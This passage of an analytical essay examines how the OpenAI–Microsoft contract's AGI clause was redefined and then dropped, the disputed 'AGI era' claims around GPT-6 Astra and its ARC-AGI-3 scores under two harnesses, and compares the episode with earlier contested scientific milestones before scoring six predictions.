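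The Decoder later reported that the 2023 contract called this threshold "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI's board would decide whether the company had reached it, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation, which gave Microsoft a way to resist a declaration it thought premature. It isn't clear how the profit test related to the original clause. The 2024 report implied that only the profit test counted, whereas The Decoder described it as an expansion of the original clause.

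OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and any profit above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. The new profit threshold marked roughly when OpenAI could pay its investors everything it owed them, so it was a sensible point for their rights to end. But it was a bad test of general intelligence, because a program that only traded shares could pass it. The companies had redefined the milestone as something easier to put in a contract, although they would still have had to agree on a forecast of profits.

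### A panel nobody saw

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its rights beyond 2030. The two sides reportedly discussed a compromise that would replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a higher threshold. OpenAI executives had also reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. That declaration would have been hard to defend under the Charter's definition, because programming is only one kind of work, but as in the example above, even a weak claim can be useful as a threat.

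The companies reached a deal on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Verification would matter much less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. It would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's rights to "research", meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights would also last only until AGI.

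The deal reduced the conflict of interest in another way. Microsoft now owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would indirectly recover about 27 cents of every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying it. In the example above, it would get back about $8.6 billion of the $32 billion. Microsoft would still lose about $23.4 billion, and OpenAI's other shareholders would gain.

GeekWire described the panel as the body that would declare AGI, but OpenAI kept the power to start the process. If OpenAI never made a declaration, the panel would have nothing to verify. The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but the announcement included no way to deal with a late declaration.

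The companies did not name the panel's members or publish its criteria, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out in November 2025. Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, noted that they had not disclosed who would choose the experts. The announcement also did not specify the burden of proof. Suppose the panel thought a system was probably AGI but worried that it might fail at jobs nobody had tested. OpenAI would win if it only had to show that its claim was more likely true than false, but lose if it had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Nor did the companies say whether the experts could test unreleased models, whether they had to be unanimous, or whether either side could appeal.

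These gaps would have made a verdict hard for outsiders to trust. DARPA's confidential assessment of Microsoft's qubits did not persuade the critics, and an AGI panel would probably have had the same trouble. However good its members were, the public would have seen only their verdict.

The two chief executives also seemed to doubt that the term was useful. In February 2025 Nadella said that for a company to award itself an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and in August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". OpenAI wrote in March that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems rather than a sudden change, but the contract it signed seven months later still depended on a single moment when AGI is reached.

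### From a trigger to fixed dates

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that day that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They did not give the definition or describe the process.

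Two months later the trigger was gone. The new terms, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced in the same words on 27 April, compare with the October terms as follows:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
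| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Other companies' clouds | Microsoft's Azure has the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to outside software until AGI | OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud |

Only the licence to models and products runs to 2032; the revenue-share payments end in 2030. The 2030 limit on research rights comes from the October announcement, and the companies have not said publicly whether it still applies.

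The April announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, but it says the payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the clause no longer applied. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, read it the same way. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that there would no longer be a panel and that OpenAI might never have to announce AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the term no longer had contractual force.

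### Why the companies dropped it

One explanation is that the companies decided AGI was too vague to be a legal condition. The executives' remarks support this, as does the April announcement's promise of "long-term clarity" and "greater predictability". A date is much easier to enforce than a definition the parties find unhelpful.

The other explanation is that the companies were trading commercial terms, including the clause. OpenAI got a cap on its payments and the freedom to sell through other clouds. Microsoft stopped paying its own revenue share to OpenAI, and a declaration of AGI could no longer end OpenAI's payments before 2030. But Microsoft gave up the chance that those payments would continue after 2030 if the panel had still not verified AGI.

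The timing suggests that the April change was part of a trade rather than a response to the vagueness of AGI. The term was just as vague in October 2025, when the companies kept it in the contract even though both chief executives had already criticised it in public. They reaffirmed it in February. By April, AGI was not noticeably harder to define, but OpenAI's commercial position had changed. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in the company, and Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft had hinted at disputing the related cloud deal. Under the February terms, some of the business OpenAI won with Amazon would still have had to run on Azure. The April terms removed that requirement.

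The October deal looks like a trade as well. According to GeekWire, funding led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring by the end of the year, and the restructuring depended on Microsoft. That put Microsoft in a strong position to demand changes to the clause.

The vagueness of AGI probably helped make the trade possible. When neither side can predict how a panel or court would rule, both may prefer a fixed date to the risk of losing. A precise trigger would have been easier to value, and the companies might have kept it. They acted in April because they needed a new deal, but the vagueness of AGI may explain why they gave up this particular term.

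Emails and drafts from the negotiations would help to show which mattered more. If the companies tried and failed to write criteria for the panel or choose its members, that would be strong evidence that they found AGI unworkable. If they never tried, and their papers show Microsoft offering a lower cap on payments in return for removing the clause, the commercial explanation would be much stronger. The documents in GeekWire's account can't settle this, because they date from before the April deal and Musk's side selected them to support its case. Later contracts could also provide evidence, because a company that had really concluded that AGI was unfit as a legal condition would be unlikely to use it as one again.

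## OpenAI's "AGI era" statement of September 2026

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended that day's press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, and OpenAI never announced in its own name that it had built AGI. By the time of the launch, calling a system AGI no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

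### Whether it was a declaration

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been inconsistent about AGI for some time. He suggested that it might already have "whooshed by" unnoticed, Windows Central reported. In the summer of 2026, he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, was near the threshold, according to a Chinese report, 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Then, days before the launch, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

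Brockman was more enthusiastic at the briefing, but careful in his wording. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes an account from the technology site The New Stack, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

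Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and credits the line to an interview he recorded before the launch. But he was vaguer in the published transcript, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said "we're into the AGI era now", and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

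News reports turned this into different claims. TechRepublic wrote in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) that Brockman had "declared" the new era. Constantin (2026) went further in the headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Bauschard (2026) disagreed in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, writing that OpenAI had not officially declared anything and that Brockman was making "a historical claim" about how the period would look in retrospect.

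Bauschard's reading fits the words best. Brockman made a milestone claim but not a declaration, because he spoke for himself and did not say yes when asked whether the company was making one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most intelligent but does not say that it is AGI. Still, Brockman was the company's president, promoting its product at its own event. OpenAI got the headlines a declaration would have brought without defending a definition. Siegler thought Brockman was treating AGI as "a marketing term", and Altman had just called it roughly the same thing.

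OpenAI may have had reasons to avoid a precise test even earlier. According to a Wired report cited by Fortune (2025), people inside the company argued over a paper on measuring AI progress. Some worried that publishing it could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later.

Huang was blunter. He wrote on 6 September that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, that "AGI has arrived", and that another 400,000 processors were coming online next, according to Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. He runs Nvidia, so he had an obvious interest in people believing that more processors lead to AGI.

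Huang had already said in the spring that AGI was here, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas had argued the same of the early language models in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig, another prominent AI researcher. The claims of September 2026 attracted more attention, partly because Astra had just done extremely well on a test with "AGI" in its name.

### A test made of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. It applies Chollet's standard of learning efficiency. Players get no instructions. In one game, they have to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols while working out by experiment what the controls do, what is dangerous and what counts as winning.

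People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. This slightly favors people because it excludes anyone who got stuck.

When the test was new, in spring 2026, the best AI models could hardly play it. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In September, Astra scored up to 99.9%. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. At that rate, a level that takes the median person 60 actions would take Astra about 29.

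ARC Prize had expected that even after AI could finish the games, it would still need far more actions than people because it would have to try more things before it understood them. Its staff now say that this is true of brute-force methods, but that a leading model plays about as efficiently as a person once it has grasped the rules.

### Why Astra got two scores

Astra scored 99.9% with one testing setup and at most 62.7% with another. Both scores are genuine, and they differ because of the harness, the software that shows a model the current state of the game and passes back its moves.

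ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model keep only the notes it chose to write down from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools for managing memory. It also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the earlier part of a conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI lets users choose how much reasoning Astra does before it acts, and ARC Prize tested six settings:

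| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its memory intact than at the highest setting with notes alone. It seems that Astra could understand most of the games, but that in the Standard harness it often lost track of what it had worked out. Extra reasoning made up for some of that loss, perhaps because it led to better notes.

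The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the result the benchmark supports. This is another dispute about the system boundary, since it depends on whether OpenAI's memory software counts as part of Astra. The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their own thoughts. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and a common setup is better for comparing different companies' models.

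OpenAI's announcement blurred the second comparison. Its table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and only a footnote disclosed that Astra had used a different harness. OpenAI said the changes brought the test closer to real use and did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. If the other two models used the Standard harness, as the footnote implies, Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, which is still eight times the score of OpenAI's previous model.

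Astra was efficient in some respects, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize had paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought roughly 1,470 attempts.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." According to The Next Web, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its response was not an example of the AI effect. It is now working on tests of open-ended invention and of whether AI can improve itself.

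### Longer tasks and real work

Astra scored much lower on tests that resemble paid work. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer software, it scored 72.6%, including credit for partly finished tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, it scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%.

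OpenAI's table has no human scores, so these percentages alone do not show that Astra is worse than people. An accountant, for example, would probably fail many of the programming tasks. But the results do make it hard to argue that anyone could hand a typical office job to Astra and expect it to go well.

In the same table, Astra scored 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If AGI means doing well at many things, Anthropic's model has a better claim to it than Astra by this measure, and Astra is almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Brockman did not call AGI at its release.

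According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that outside researchers thought Astra's records relied on heavy prompt optimisation and found OpenAI's testing opaque. ARC Prize's results are more trustworthy than most of the others in this respect, because it ran the test itself and published both scores.

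Astra also helped produce new mathematics. Mathematicians had known since 2014 that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this bound to 240, and Astra helped reduce it to 186. Astra also improved a term that had not changed for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

Within days of launching Astra, OpenAI published its most famous mathematical result of that month, a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. Anyone who cites the proof to show that Astra is AGI makes that mistake, although the proof is good evidence of what OpenAI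 can build.

### What the critics said

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures adaptability and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) rather than all of human intelligence.

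The second point is sound, and ARC Prize agrees with it. The first assumes that a single childish mistake disqualifies a system, which is a very strict standard. People make predictable mistakes too, such as falling for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. It matters more whether Astra's failures would stop it from doing things people need to do.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions of AGI. The Charter's definition refers to "economically valuable work", and she pointed out that wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward help determine which work is economically valuable. OpenAI has also described AGI as "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans it meant, what they would be smarter at, and with what tools. The choice of tools matters in practice, since a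 change in the memory tools moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 percentage points.

She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI, because no stable definition exists to judge it against. But if AGI cannot be measured, nobody knows whether Astra has achieved it, so her argument works equally well against anyone who says it has not.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a more definite standard. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had earlier proposed ten very different tasks, ranging from learning a new video game to writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. They agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society reports that Marcus referred to this list when he replied to Huang. The list's great advantage is that he had committed to it in advance. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are directly relevant to the video game task, and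 its work on Navier–Stokes is relevant to another, turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Astra had not shown that it could do eight of the ten.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has long argued that large language models do not generalise far enough beyond their training data. Of Astra's results, its ARC-AGI-3 score is probably the most relevant to his objection, because ARC Prize tested Astra on games that were not public. But these were small games with fixed rules, and an AI could learn them quickly without being able to adapt to an unfamiliar job or a new science.

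### The case for calling Astra AGI

A good argument for the claim would rest on the range of things Astra can do rather than on any single score. In March, AI models knew a great deal but could hardly cope with an unfamiliar game that any member of the public could learn. Six months later, Astra learned such games with less trial and error than most people. It could also operate desktop software, write programs, find unknown security flaws and contribute to research on prime numbers. It is difficult to name a person who can do all of that. A general intelligence surely doesn't have to be the best at everything, since no human is.

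Supporters can add that the sceptics' remaining examples are often beyond most people too. Hardly anyone could write a Pulitzer-winning book, so writing one is an odd test of human-level ability.

This argument is persuasive about breadth but weaker on reliability. People with ordinary jobs get most of their routine tasks right for years at a time, while Astra failed a large share of the tasks in tests of professional work. Bauschard, an education writer who was impressed by Astra, called it "proto-AGI". He saw no evidence yet that it had robust ability across the full range of real life or outperformed people at most economically valuable work.

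### How the verdict depends on the definition

Much of the disagreement comes from how people weigh strengths against weaknesses. Suppose a typical adult scores 80 on each of ten ability tests, and a system scores 100 on eight of them and 20 on the other two. The system's average of 84 is higher than the adult's, but it fails if it has to reach 80 on every test. Brockman's supporters tend to judge by the average and Walsh by the lowest scores, so they could agree on all ten scores and still disagree about whether the system is AGI.

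Definitions also differ in what they measure, and most belong to one of five families. Applied to Astra, they give roughly these results:

| What the definition measures | Evidence about Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on many cognitive tasks | Very high scores in mathematics, science and security | Probably |
| Ability to replace paid workers | 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not shown |
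| Level of ability and range of tasks | Strong in many areas, uneven in others | At a low level, yes |
| Profile of human mental abilities | No complete profile | Unknown |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Beat the human baseline in closed games | Partly |

Performance on many tasks is the easiest standard for a language model to meet. Aguilera Briones had already accepted the claim under that kind of definition when scoring the systems of 2024 and 2025. Astra's results strengthen the claim under that definition, but they don't give a reason to accept the definition itself.

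An economic definition of AGI requires evidence from workplaces. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, one of the older proposals that the AGI Society lists, measures the share of human jobs a machine could do acceptably. Benchmarks can help estimate this share, but they leave out much of what a job involves, such as noticing that a customer has asked for the wrong thing. Evidence that companies use Astra would not be enough either, because a tool can make workers more productive without being able to replace any of them.

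Google DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" defines several levels of AGI rather than a single threshold. It placed ChatGPT at the lowest level, "emerging" AGI, which requires a system to match or slightly exceed an unskilled person over a wide range of tasks. On that scale, a form of AGI arrived three years before Astra. The next level requires at least the median performance of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Astra may have reached it, but confirming this would require testing it against skilled adults on a representative range of tasks.

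The psychometric definition by 33 authors checks separately for abilities such as long-term memory, so strength in mathematics cannot compensate for a poor memory. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show why the definition is hard to apply. Astra earned one score using OpenAI's software, which let it remember what it had learned during a game, and the other with only its notes. An assessor would first have to decide which of those counts as the system's own memory. Even the better result covers only memory within a single game, not whether Astra could remember a colleague's preferences for a year.

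Astra changed the evidence most on learning efficiency. Aguilera Briones had rejected the claim under Chollet's definition, using evidence from before ARC-AGI-3 existed. Astra has now beaten the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's foundation designed, but the test covers only one kind of skill, while his definition includes any skill a human can acquire.

The AGI Society's comparison includes many older tests, but its evidence for Astra is patchy. Astra's entry is "Prior GPT evidence" for both Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. Astra can very likely do whatever earlier GPT models did, but this is an inference from their results. The coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee, which Astra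 could not attempt without a robot to control. The society concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and says that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

### After the launch

Investors could not react directly because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in September 2026. By contrast, IBM's shares moved when Deep Blue won, and Alphabet's moved when Google announced its Willow chip. OpenAI was widely expected to go public, and a successful claim to AGI might help it sell shares. But Altman told CNBC on 29 September that he had no timeline for an offering, according to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026). Even if Brockman's words were meant to prepare the market for an offering, nothing OpenAI did that month suggests that it was close.

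At the event Constantin was covering, Altman said that OpenAI had reached a different milestone, an "AI research intern", which it had set in October 2025 as a goal for September 2026. The phrase is also vague, but it describes a particular kind of work, and other people can ask how much research the system does. Siegler had already argued that AI's growing role in building its successors mattered far more than a declaration of AGI. Earlier OpenAI models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

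No government had a rule that depended on whether Astra was AGI. Constantin's report on the launch described the American government's review of new models before release as voluntary and not an official clearance. The European Union had no pre-release check. OpenAI's own safety policy did have a threshold with consequences. Astra was the company's first model to reach the policy's "critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI delayed the release for more testing once it realised that this might happen. Like the American export rules for quantum computers, the policy refers to something fairly specific that a machine can do. OpenAI would have had the same reason to delay if Brockman had never mentioned AGI. Later that autumn, it paused some training and cancelled a planned GPT-6.1 Astra, both because of safety concerns and not the AGI label.

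Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 was brief. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, less than six weeks after Astra's launch. By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon had 99.09% and OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 had 100%. The test had not become easy, because some other new models still scored almost nothing, including Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, at 2.82%. If a nearly perfect score made Astra AGI, then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all built AGI by mid-November.

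Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi have let people bet on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by a certain date. The price of such a contract reflects the probability of an announcement, though it is easily misread as the probability that AGI will exist. Suppose a contract pays $1 if OpenAI officially announces AGI before the end of the year. A trader who is 90% sure that Astra is AGI but sees only a 5% chance of an official announcement should pay no more than 5 cents. A trader who thinks Astra is nothing special but expects OpenAI to make the claim anyway to attract investors should pay much more.

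Brockman's remarks show how settling such a contract can go wrong. "Welcome to the AGI era" should not have been enough under a rule that requires an announcement by the company, since he avoided saying that OpenAI was making one. But his belief that OpenAI had reached AGI might have counted under a rule that accepts a public statement by a senior executive. Two traders who read the same transcript and agreed about everything Astra can do could still have had opposite claims to the money.

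## What the cases share and what they predict

The table compares ten earlier disputes, which offer some evidence of how companies, critics and officials will behave if AGI is announced. Time to closure ends when most specialists had stopped contesting the claim. That date is always a judgment, because nobody announces that a dispute is over.

| Case | Test fixed beforehand? | Adjudicator | Main dispute | Time to closure | What closed it | Money; rules; attention |
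|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion, 1989 | No | Federal panel, appointed afterwards | Was the result right? | About 8 months | Failed repeats, missing neutrons | $5 million from Utah; no new rules; decades of stigma |
| Dolly, 1997 | No | None | Was she the clone of an adult? | 17 months | DNA tests, cloned mice | No clear effect; US funding ban on cloning people; no clear effect |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Yes | Fredkin Prize | Fairness, and what chess proves | A few years for fairness; meaning never settled | Stronger programs | IBM's shares rose; none; little change |
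| Hwang's stem cells, 2004 | No | His university, afterwards | Were the data real? | 23 months | Inquiry into his records | Unclear; Korean limits on egg use; the field declined |
| Synthetic cell, 2010 | No | None | Was it "creating life"? | Never settled | Nothing | Unclear; advice only; unclear |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes | Match referees | Hardly any | Days | A clear score | Asian programmes, partly planned already; none; unclear |
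| Google's supremacy claim, 2019 | Yes | None | Weak baseline | 3 to 5 years | Better classical methods | Little effect; none; more work on simulation |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Yes | CASP | What "solved" meant | Scores at once; about 4 years for single proteins | Useful predictions, a Nobel Prize | Little effect; none; more work on function |
| Ignition, 2022 | Yes | None, but outsiders set the test | Which energy to count | Result at once | Published figures, repeat shots | No clear jump; none; at least one new company |
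| Microsoft's qubit, 2025 | Only Microsoft's own | DARPA, in private | Does the effect exist? | Open after 21 months | Nothing yet | DARPA support; none; reanalysis of data |

### Why some arguments ended sooner

Disputes over whether a result was right ended soonest when outsiders could repeat the work with their own equipment. The cold fusion experiment needed only palladium, heavy water and a power supply, so other laboratories started trying to repeat it within hours. Dolly's critics had to wait for more pregnancies. Microsoft's rivals don't have its devices, so they argue about its data. Hwang's fraud lasted almost two years, probably because rivals who failed to copy his work could blame their own lack of skill. The fraud was exposed within about two months of the first public accusation, once investigators could read his laboratory's records.

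Arguments about a baseline took years to settle because the rival had to improve first. Nobody really won the arguments about meaning. Physicists replaced "supremacy" with "advantage", the Nobel committee honoured "protein structure prediction" rather than a solution to folding, and OpenAI and Microsoft replaced AGI with dates in their agreement.

Five of the claimants met a test set beforehand. Hardly anyone denied that AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the laser had passed. Google's test was less help because it measured only the quantum processor, and the claim also depended on what supercomputers could do. These cases don't prove that setting a test beforehand shortens a dispute, since a team that expects a clear win has more reason to enter a contest.

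Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards, who study scientific controversies, describe a traditional view that fits the table fairly well. On this view, a controversy is two disputes, one about knowledge, which experiments can settle, and one about everything else, which may go on indefinitely. They also describe a rival view, in which a controversy closes because of the pressures and interests of the community that judges the claim. Their example is Linus Pauling's claim that huge doses of vitamin C help cancer patients. Two Mayo Clinic trials, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit, and a traditional account ends with those results. On the rival account, the researchers also designed the trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, and Pauling's opponents then denied him a platform and blocked further trials.

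The cold fusion entry in the table could also have another explanation. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) quotes the philosopher Huw Price, who blamed a "reputation trap" for scientists ignoring later results. In his view, they "knew" cold fusion was pseudoscience only because attempts to repeat the experiment had failed 25 years earlier. The two accounts are compatible if they apply to different years. Failed repeats and the arithmetic about neutrons were good reasons to reject the claim in 1989, and fear for one's reputation then helped to keep the subject closed. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp made the general point in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) that the word "closure" doesn't distinguish a final resolution from an ending that falls short of the truth. The times in the table therefore measure how long people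 argued, which may differ from how long they took to reach the right answer.

### Six predictions

These predictions apply when a leading AI company or one of its senior executives says publicly that AGI has arrived. The confidence levels are roughly what the older cases alone justify.

| Prediction | Confidence | Score by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the first month, most named experts who reject the claim accept the reported results and dispute what they amount to | 80% | Right |
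| Five years later, no single year is the answer of more than half of AI researchers asked when AGI arrived | 85% | Due in 2031; on course |
| Within 90 days, a government or company commits at least $1 billion and gives the claim as a reason in an official document | 60% | Wrong, on the public record |
| For two years, no new American, EU or Chinese law uses a finding of AGI as its trigger | 90% | Due in 2028; on course |
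| Within six months, the owner of the main test the claimant cites says it is working on a harder or different one | 85% | Right |
| If claimant and critics agree on a judge and a pass mark beforehand, they stop disputing whether the system passed within six months | 70% | Not tested |

If the six predictions were independent and their confidence levels were correct, the chance of all six coming true would be about 22%, so at least one miss was likely. The scores are also higher than a real forecast would have earned, because the predictions were chosen in December 2026 with knowledge of what Brockman said in September. The scores therefore show only whether his claim fits the older pattern.

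Critics of AlphaFold and the synthetic cell mostly accepted the results and disputed the words used to describe them. In the cases of cold fusion, Dolly and Microsoft's qubit, critics doubted the results themselves. A released AI model is more like AlphaFold, because thousands of people can try it. None of the leading doubters in September (Walsh, Johnson, Knoop, Marcus and Goertzel) said that Astra's results were false. Goertzel, who uses Astra, told Musser that he could do everything it does, only more slowly, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

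Some people did attack the numbers. The Next Web reported that OpenAI changed some figures after publication, including the score of a competitor's model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, which fell from 87.8% to 78%. Correcting a rival's score downward invites suspicion, but it doesn't affect Astra's own scores.

**Agreement on a date.** Seven years after Google's claim, physicists still disagree about whether anyone has achieved quantum advantage. Deep Blue's win and the ignition shot, by contrast, have exact dates that everyone accepts, because the test for each was simple and already in place. AGI has no such test, and even OpenAI's leaders have given different answers. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, one executive said that AGI would arrive by the end of the year, another put progress at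 80%, and a third called it a spiritual concept.

A dispute over whether AGI has arrived is almost no evidence either way, because true and false claims both cause disputes. Huxiu argues that the disagreement itself shows AGI has not arrived, since a real arrival would have ended it, but the older cases contradict this. Dolly was a genuine clone throughout the 17 months in which biologists could reasonably doubt it, and AlphaFold's predictions were accurate while people were still arguing about the word "solved".

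Funding sometimes follows a claimed milestone and sometimes precedes it. Utah's legislature paid for cold fusion before anyone had confirmed it, and South Korea announced its trillion-won programme two days after AlphaGo's victory. The American quantum programme and the fusion boom, however, both began before their famous results. In the 90 days after Brockman's remark, no public document appeared that both committed $1 billion and cited the claim, which fits the view that a declaration changes nothing.

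A more likely explanation is that investors had already committed their money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how hype convinces people that an opportunity is closing, so they invest for fear of missing out. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026) cites research showing that quantum scientists have exaggerated the expected benefits of their work to secure funding. If expectations attract the money, much of it will arrive before a declaration. A better prediction would have covered the effect of AGI claims in the years before September 2026, although separating that from the effect of useful products would be very difficult.

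**New rules will probably name particular uses or technical measures rather than AGI.** Clinton's order covered cloning people, not sheep, and American export controls on quantum computers specify qubits and error rates. Fear of a particular use may also influence funding. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* cites Mehnert's suggestion that alarm about codebreaking could direct money towards post-quantum cryptography, codes that a quantum computer shouldn't be able to break. The synthetic cell is a partial exception, because people feared several uses and the government added no binding rules. The best evidence against the prediction is the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which shows that competent lawyers will sometimes make AGI a contractual trigger. But only two parties had to agree to it, and they later removed the term.

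The "critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety policy follows the usual pattern. According to Axios, a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, an ability testers can check for without a theory of intelligence.

**Where attention goes.** After Deep Blue, researchers turned to Go. After Google's claim, physicists worked on better classical simulations and on results that others could verify. After the cold fusion claim, by contrast, most scientists left the subject. ARC Prize was already working on new kinds of test when it published Astra's results, and it will report scores from both harnesses in future, according to The Next Web. ARC Prize's case fits the pattern easily, because a test's owner needs a new test after a result of 99.9%, whatever the company's president says.

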